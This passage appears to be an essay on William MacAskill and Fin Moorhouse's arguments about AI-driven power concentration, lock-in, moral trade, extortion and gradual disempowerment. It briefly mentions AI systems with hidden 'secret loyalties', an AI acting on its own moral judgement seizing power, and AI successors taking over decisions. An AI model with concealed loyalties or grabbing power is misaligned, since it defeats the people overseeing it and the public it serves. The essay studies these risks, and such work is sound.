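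Someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with a favoured way of life may value resources in proportion to their quantity. If two such rivals correctly put their chances of winning at 60% and 40%, each would demand at least that share of the resources. Neither would gain from a deal, and the slightest overconfidence on either side would rule one out. They would have a reason to bargain if the race itself were destructive. If it wasted a tenth of the resources, they would accept as little as 54% and 36%. Even so, people with the most expansive ambitions are the hardest to bring into a deal and would be among the most dangerous winners.

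Countries can make a deal only before they know who will win, because a country that is certain to win will demand everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about domestic politics. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but people who later see that they could be in that group will resist restrictions meant to prevent a takeover.

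MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a veil of ignorance, a phrase best known from Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of society without knowing their place in it. The countries in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example have a fair idea of their odds of winning, so the terms depend on bargaining strength. With the same square-root values, a country with a 1% chance of winning would settle for a guaranteed share of 0.01%. Wiblin raised this problem when MacAskill suggested dividing space resources among all countries, perhaps in proportion to GDP. He expected the United States and China to divide the resources between themselves, since Indonesia was never going to win the race. MacAskill agreed that they might, but said that even this would spread power more widely than a single winner would and reduce the risk of conflict. That is a good argument for the result, but Indonesians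 would still have no say in it.

### Keeping the bargain

Wiblin also doubted that a country in the lead would keep its promise. MacAskill replied that other countries might still be able to stop it by acting together if its lead were small, and that their threats would be more credible if the country were breaking an explicit agreement. He added that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world after 1945. Wiblin pointed out that domination then would have taken far more violence than claiming resources in space, and MacAskill agreed that the temptation would be greater this time.

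An AI-enforced treaty might make the promise binding, but it would raise the lock-in paradox again. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this commitment technology among the causes of value lock-in, because such an agreement could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret it.

MacAskill usually proposes giving new institutions an end date to avoid unwanted permanence. He and Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, studied Intelsat, the first global satellite communications company, as a model for an international project to build AGI. The United States made most of the decisions, but European countries had a significant role. In the early 1960s, the members agreed to renegotiate within about a decade. The United States accepted that it would have less power by then because it mostly cared about the next ten years of the Cold War.

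The analogy with Intelsat fails because Intelsat's strongest member expected to become weaker, whereas the winner of a race to superintelligence would be far stronger by the time of renegotiation and could refuse to share. A power-sharing treaty with an end date might therefore expire when the weaker side most needed it. MacAskill told Wiblin that delaying lock-in could backfire by giving power-seekers more time, and that his modelling had made improving the terms of lock-in look more promising.

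MacAskill still thinks the design of an AGI project matters a great deal, because a project with a large enough lead could become the world's government in practice without anyone voting for it. Forethought (2026) has since published work on an international AGI project and on a convention to deal with the intelligence explosion. To decide when a convention should meet, governments could use an idea from the 2025 paper and agree in advance on a trigger, such as the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers.

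### Spreading power and choosing who holds it

Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's other proposals would give more people a say. They want democratic countries to share the data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry, and many parties to have access to the best AI. They also want international agreement before anyone sends missions beyond the solar system. These measures fit the idea of a fair process, though limiting the hardware to democracies also reflects a judgement about which governments will use it well.

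MacAskill's case against dictators is mostly about outcomes, and rests on their likely character and the lack of open debate. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that a smaller ruling group will probably hold fewer value systems, which leaves fewer opportunities for moral trade, although diversity also has drawbacks. These reasons are much weaker if the person about to take over is kind and has outspoken advisers. An objection based on fair process would still apply, because nobody authorised that person to rule.

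The proposal to empower responsible actors depends even more on outcomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse want the key decision-makers to be humble, cooperative, competent and morally serious, and they call on voters, investors, customers and journalists to help such people and hinder others. They also propose a "union of concerned computer scientists", whose members would refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. Wiblin observed that a few thousand researchers now have enormous leverage but are working hard to automate the work that gives it to them. The conditions he and MacAskill discussed were modest, such as requiring that the AI not assist a coup.

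It is hard to decide who counts as responsible. Voters have a recognised right to choose their leaders, but an investor or engineer who steers power towards a favoured executive has influence that the public can't easily check. A union that insists only on safeguards against coups avoids most of this problem, because people who disagree about which leader is best can still support it.

The two aims also conflict over speed. To slow the intelligence explosion, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and its allies could build a large lead and then use it to proceed carefully. But a country would also need a large lead to dominate everyone else, so the plan depends on the leader's promise to share. They also note that merging all AGI development into one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but increase the risk that a few people seize control of it.

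### AI that refuses to help

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with "intensely power-seeking actions", even legal ones. A coup has always needed many willing participants, and AI refusals would preserve some of the protection this provides. Refusing only illegal requests isn't enough, since a leader might use lawful emergency powers to dismantle the opposition, or change the law first.

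But an AI can't judge by the amount of power at stake either. A presidential campaign seeks a great deal of power, and so does a resistance movement trying to remove a usurper. To tell these apart from a coup, the AI needs some standard of legitimate power, meaning power that its holder has a right to exercise. MacAskill and Moorhouse never define one in the main text. They use the phrase "legitimate power" once, when warning that some rights for digital people could make an AI takeover easier, and there it seems to mean little more than power gained through accepted channels. They ask what an AI should do if the President gives an order that may violate the Constitution, and how confident it would need to be before refusing, but they don't answer.

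A month later, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, called for rules on the legitimate use of AI and listed candidates in an appendix. They also called for technical measures to enforce the rules. These measures matter because one danger the paper describes is AI with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so a model publicly said to refuse everyone might still obey one person.

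One possible standard is accountability. An AI could refuse any request that would take away other people's means of restraining or removing whoever the request benefits. It would then help a candidate win an election but not cancel the next one. This standard would cover most coups, but it would miss a country that gained power by building solar farms around the Sun, because that would leave every existing court and parliament in place.

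If AI companies write the standard, they decide which requests from elected leaders their products will refuse, and voters never gave them that authority. Wiblin also raised the concern that an AI trained to act on its own moral judgement might be more likely to seize power itself. MacAskill replied that an AI can have strong views and still respect limits, like a committed libertarian who works only within the law and never deceives anyone. This reply works well for refusals, because refusing to take part in something is much less dangerous than acting to prevent it.

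### Tools for deciding together

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want AI to help people make better decisions. AI systems could check facts and arguments during debates, make forecasts with a public track record, and advise on policy. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. AI negotiators could share their governments' secrets with each other, find a deal, and then forget everything except its terms. That would help with the bargain over superintelligence, where exaggerated confidence can prevent agreement.

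The same abilities could serve propaganda, and people who learn to fear manipulation may stop listening to good arguments too. If only a few leaders have superintelligent advice, their decisions may improve while everyone else finds it harder to hold them to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour wide access to AI tools, except for dangerous knowledge such as how to make biological weapons. They also want governments to remove the rules that keep civil servants from using the best models.

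Wiblin asked whether such technical proposals miss the real complaint, which may be that a few countries, companies and individuals already have too much power. MacAskill partly agreed, but said power is still widely spread compared with the worst case, in which one person holds all of it. He also expects many bad decisions to come from overload, when leaders face ten enormous developments in a day and have time for two. Better advice would help with overload, but it wouldn't change who holds power today.

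### Losing power when nobody seizes it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any coup or coordinated power grab. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, citizens and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need disappears. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for example, depends much less on its citizens. Companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion in its favour, and anyone who holds back from automating loses out to competitors.

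Hadshar described a related possibility on 80,000 Hours, in which elections continue but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits. In her scenario someone ends up in charge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that might leave no human in charge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list this danger as "value erosion", but most of their remedies assume that somebody is trying to take power. An AI trained not to assist a coup would have no reason to refuse to do a company's accounts or draft a minister's speech. A treaty between rivals restrains the winner of a race, but this danger can arise without a winner. Spreading AI among many companies and countries could even make things worse, because competition drives the process. Limiting that competition would take coordination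 among the competitors, and a stronger enforcement body would be a more attractive target for anyone who wanted to seize power.

Gradual disempowerment is also a problem for any standard of legitimacy based on consent. People might freely agree to each step because the AI is a better doctor, manager or adviser, and still end up unable to reverse the result. Anyone who objects to that outcome on grounds of fair process has to hold that people should keep the power to reverse their decisions, even after they have willingly given up all their other powers.

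## Whether a fair and plural process leads to good outcomes

MacAskill doubts that the future would be nearly as good as it could be even if nobody seized power, many groups shared control, and everyone had time to reflect. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly co-written with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible futures. If both figures were exact, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2% of that value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). He concedes that it is probably harder to improve the future than to prevent a catastrophe, and claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

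On this scale, extinction with no worthwhile successor scores 0, and a future in which things go exceptionally well scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call anything above that "mostly great". So if a happy, peaceful world scores only 0.05, a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a future that scores 1 is better than the certainty of that world. They admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that someone can think a gamble better without thinking it right to take it.

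### One mistake can lose most of the value

In *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay in the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" where war has ended, nature has recovered, and a hundred billion people are very happy and free to live almost as they like. They argue that a moral error could still prevent such a world from achieving most of what it might have, and that its citizens might never notice the error.

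Their main example is the treatment of digital beings, who may vastly outnumber biological people. Suppose people own them as they own software today. Even if the digital beings don't suffer, their lives could be far worse than they might have been, and most of the possible value would be lost. But giving them full voting rights could also be a mistake. The digital population would grow faster and soon hold most of the votes, and if human values are specially important, almost everything worthwhile could disappear. Caution doesn't help, because each policy is a catastrophe on some reasonable moral view.

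MacAskill and Moorhouse model the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. If five factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their expected product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures score at least half of that.

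The result depends heavily on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also do better on population and the use of space. If all five factors always took the same value, the expected product would be 1/6, about five times as high, and around 13% of futures would be mostly great. Most futures would still fall far short. The model also has no negative values, so it can't represent a future with so much suffering that it is worse than extinction.

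### Why reflection may not bring agreement

A narrow target can be easy to hit if something steers towards it. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce wings, yet natural selection produced flight more than once. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, they ask whether moral reflection could similarly steer civilisation towards a good outcome.

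For that to happen, most people with power would have to agree on the correct view of what makes a future good, and they would have to be motivated to pursue whatever is best. A woman who fights poverty, and would carry on even if she learned that something else mattered more, isn't motivated in this way. If these conditions held, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a great future, since he would work out the right values and act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of their early readers believed this.

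They think today's agreement is a poor guide to future agreement. People with very different values all want health and wealth, because these help with almost any aim. But as technology advances, a life designed for maximum pleasure would look less and less like one designed to satisfy preferences. People also agree because they benefit from conforming. Under heavy pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moral progress has often depended on wronged groups organising and protesting, but chickens can't do this, and digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude wouldn't.

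Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and faulty reasoning, but people would still choose which advisers to use and whether to listen. Politicians today pick advisers who broadly share their outlook. People might become more generous once they are rich enough to have everything they want for themselves, but billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn at a 5% return. Some selfish desires, such as wanting ever more copies of oneself, have no limit.

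MacAskill and Moorhouse then argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may strike most people as strange or even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to learn truths that would motivate them to act against their own interests. If it doesn't, everyone could learn the truth and still not act on it, just as many people agree that they should give more to charity but don't.

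If there are no moral facts, the accurate view for each person might be the one they would reach by reflecting in the way they think best. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to expect different people's reflections to lead to the same view. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Shared human preferences are far too vague to settle these questions.

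The argument is more convincing if there are no moral facts. If moral facts exist and superintelligent advisers can explain them, people might have to work hard to stay ignorant, and children who grew up with such advisers might not find the truth alien. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that convergence is more likely in that case. If beings with different preferences would almost never converge, MacAskill expects he would care less about what happens on a cosmic scale, so the failure to converge would matter less to him.

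### What moral trade can achieve

MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in partial convergence, in which a minority, perhaps as small as one in a million people weighted by their power, would reach the correct view, act on it, and trade with everyone else. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of arguments like this one, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after further analysis.

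In a moral trade, groups with different values make an exchange that leaves each better off by its own standards. Bob might agree to start recycling, which Annie cares about, if Annie stops littering, which bothers Bob. The gains could be enormous on a cosmic scale. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, most people want a common-sense utopia and would be content with the Milky Way, while a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, values all galaxies equally.

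Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and the majority controls 90% of each and the minority 10% (the numbers are invented). The majority cares only about the Milky Way, while the minority values all galaxies equally. Without trade, the majority gets 90% of what it wants and the minority gets 10%. If the minority trades its tenth of the Milky Way for the majority's share of the other 999 galaxies, the majority gets 100% and the minority 99.9%. If the minority is right about ethics, the trade makes the future about ten times as valuable.

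Now suppose the majority also wants every galaxy, for a purpose the minority considers worthless. Whatever one side gains, the other loses, so they remain at 90% and 10%. They could both benefit only if a single society served both purposes well. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom, for instance, might agree on a society that is very blissful and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such hybrids are unlikely when each side wants something highly specific. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

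The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many people will have unlimited ambitions for the wrong things. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who want as many resources as possible as among people in general. If 1% of all people were altruists, they would make up about 10% of those competing for distant galaxies, and only some of these altruists would have the correct values.

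A decision rule that looks fair can also produce a bad result. Under majority voting, the majority could ban whatever the minority values most, even if the majority gained very little from the ban. The timing of a bargain matters too, because people who would be content with the Milky Way today may want much more once they are rich enough to have satisfied their ordinary desires. This gives the minority another reason to bargain early, besides the uncertainty about who will win the race to superintelligence.

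### Threats

Groups that can bargain with each other can also extort each other. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have used to pursue what he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, he would probably prefer that she had never existed.

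Carrying out only a few threats could destroy most of the gains from trade. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things such as happiness. If a galaxy devoted to carrying out threats were four times as bad as a normal galaxy is good, threats would cancel out the value of all the other galaxies once they took up 20% of the total. At ten times as bad, about 9% would be enough. The figure would be much lower on views that give suffering still more weight, or if suffering takes few resources to produce.

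A law against threats would have to distinguish them from moral trade. If Bob pays Alice to stop farming animals, that is moral trade if she already farmed them for food, but extortion if she started only because Bob hates it. The farms could look identical, so a court would need to know what she would have done if Bob hadn't cared. Enforcing the law would also require inspectors wherever anyone could build such a farm, perhaps in other star systems, and enough force to stop the strongest group. An enforcer with that much power would bring back the lock-in paradox.

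MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that it would be stable. Groups that expect to profit from extortion have little reason to accept such a system. People with the correct values may also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat. Superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, which would help strangers trade, but the same technology could make threats more believable. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem closely and that there is little public writing on it, partly because publicity may make threats more likely.

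### How many people should share power

A small ruling group leaves fewer opportunities for moral trade, and it also may not include anyone with the correct values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a model, which it credits to MacAskill, to explore how many people should hold power given this second risk.

The model divides powerful people into types. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with the best kinds of flourishing life. "Rivals" want as many resources as possible for something incompatible. Most people are "easygoers", who are content with what is nearby, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies between them. If a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction q are rivals, the expected share of possible value with n people in power is:

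p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ]

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one person in power cares about distant galaxies at all. Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom would wipe out all the value. The table shows the result with no destroyers and with one destroyer per million people, assuming that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| People in power | No destroyers | One destroyer per million |
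|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Based on these considerations, Forethought puts the best number between 10,000 and a million, though it thinks the true figure is probably higher. It thinks one person would be somewhat unlikely to be able to destroy so much. It also expects that a ruler would reflect better with a few equals who are free to disagree.

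The numbers are guesses, and the model treats rulers as a random sample of the world's population. Conspirators would be much more alike, so 25 of them might be little better than one. An oligarchy of 10,000 people, about one in 800,000 of those now alive, would already get most of the benefit, so the model supports preventing small coups much more strongly than it supports democracy.

### Paying for what everyone wants a little

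If most people have competing ambitions, a few altruists can't achieve much. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a reason for optimism even then. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, but none of them cares enough to pay for it alone.

Suppose a million people own one distant galaxy each, and each can fill it with either simulations of themselves or happy civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000, any galaxy of happy civilisations at 1, and a galaxy of someone else's simulations at 0. Acting alone, each chooses simulations and gets 1,000. If they all agree to create happy civilisations, each gets 1,000,000. Any group of more than 1,000 people would gain from such a deal, but a dictator with the same values who owned all the galaxies would fill every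 one with simulations of himself.

Each person does best if everyone else pays for a shared good. A contract that requires unanimous agreement fails if one person refuses. If 90% is enough, each person can hope that the others will reach the threshold without them. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good, and nobody would then ask them to contribute. Forethought concludes that the best approach is probably to spread power widely under one or a few governments that can tax people to fund what they vote for.

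This is in tension with the morally exploratory world, in which communities experiment under their own rules. Forethought warns against a future of millions of independent states with no way to make them contribute. A common tax could leave communities a good deal of freedom, but someone would have to decide what it pays for. People might vote to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave most of space empty. Nationalists who value their nation's benefit 100 times as much as the universal good would do better to cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

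Spreading power can also reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources and everyone wants one unit for themselves before spending anything on others. A dictator would keep one and spend 999 on the shared good. If 900 people held power and each cared only slightly about the shared good, they would keep 900 and spend 100, even if they could cooperate perfectly. The case for spreading power depends on people's selfish desires being hard to satisfy.

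### If a benevolent few would do better

In these arguments, a fair process matters as a means to good outcomes. MacAskill explicitly leaves aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. Forethought likewise leaves the unfairness and illegitimacy of coups out of its calculation, and says that including them would probably favour spreading power more widely.

In the model above, sharing power widely yields at most 50%, because rivals take half of the distant galaxies, while giving everything to a known bodhisattva would yield 100%. Judging by outcomes alone, anyone more than 50% sure that a candidate is a bodhisattva should therefore prefer that the candidate rule.

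In practice, that much confidence would be very hard to justify. Forethought's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. Rivals can be just as devoted and far-sighted, so a candidate's sincerity wouldn't be enough. This is a good reason to distrust self-appointed saviours, but better evidence could overturn it. If interpretability research one day allowed people to verify an AI's values, that confidence might be justified for an AI even though it couldn't be for any human candidate.

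MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider whether their pessimism about convergence gives readers a reason to seek power for themselves. They imagine someone who holds a billionth of the world's power and could increase it a hundredfold over a lifetime. If people never converge, the extra power might improve the future by a millionth as much as total control would. If humans, aliens and AIs would all tend to converge under good conditions, the same person could probably do more by helping civilisation survive or improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we should act mainly on the possibility of convergence, because more is at stake if it would happen.

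This reasoning works for almost everyone, but it fails for the people most able to seize power. A president or the head of a leading AI company might have a 5% chance of gaining control of everything, far more than one part in a million. MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who can enormously multiply their power. To condemn a coup by such a person even if it would turn out well, MacAskill needs a moral limit on how people may pursue good outcomes. He leaves room for one by saying he doesn't claim that people should always maximise the good whatever the means, but he doesn't explain in these essays what the limit is.

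### Aiming for the best, and who should inherit the future

MacAskill posted the series on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, and Moorhouse answered questions about it there. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a great future to sailing to a small island. A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that the best futures are a narrow target, but questioned whether society should aim for it. The commenter saw society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship so that it reliably moves to better ones. The commenter suggested that if we will probably miss the island anyway, we could settle for a very good region that is easier to reach and hard to leave.

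The two sides may not be far apart in practice, because viatopia is largely a proposal for improving the ship. But they disagree about whether a good region should be hard to leave. The commenter thinks this would protect against decline, while MacAskill thinks it could lock in a mediocre future.

Another participant argued that if future people will be very different from us, we should expect the future to be neutral in value. Moorhouse replied that someone might still be optimistic if they trusted future reflection, or if what they wanted took few enough resources to secure through trade. He also warned against treating a future that scores close to zero as if it contained nothing good. A common-sense utopia might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible, but its joy and freedom would be real, and could far exceed all the good that humanity has enjoyed so far.

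Moorhouse thinks the question about difference reflects a deeper disagreement. On what he calls the "humanity forever" view, great futures resemble our world and keep recognisably human values. To people who hold this view, a future in which AI successors make the decisions might seem empty, even if those successors reflect carefully and do nothing that offends us. Others think a great future must be radically different, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge, and Moorhouse cites the writer Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor" as an example. Both sides want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

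Moorhouse takes neither side and suggests that the two might be able to compromise. His work with MacAskill weakens one common defence of "humanity forever", that humans would all agree after enough reflection while AIs and aliens would not. If the target is as narrow as he and MacAskill believe, shared humanity isn't enough to make people agree. But someone can want human values to survive without expecting humans to agree, just as a person can want their language to survive whatever people say in it.

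A compromise is possible if the people who want a human future care only about Earth and the nearby stars. They could leave the distant galaxies to very different minds, and both sides would get nearly everything they want. But if they object to such minds running any part of the universe, the two sides are rivals for every galaxy.
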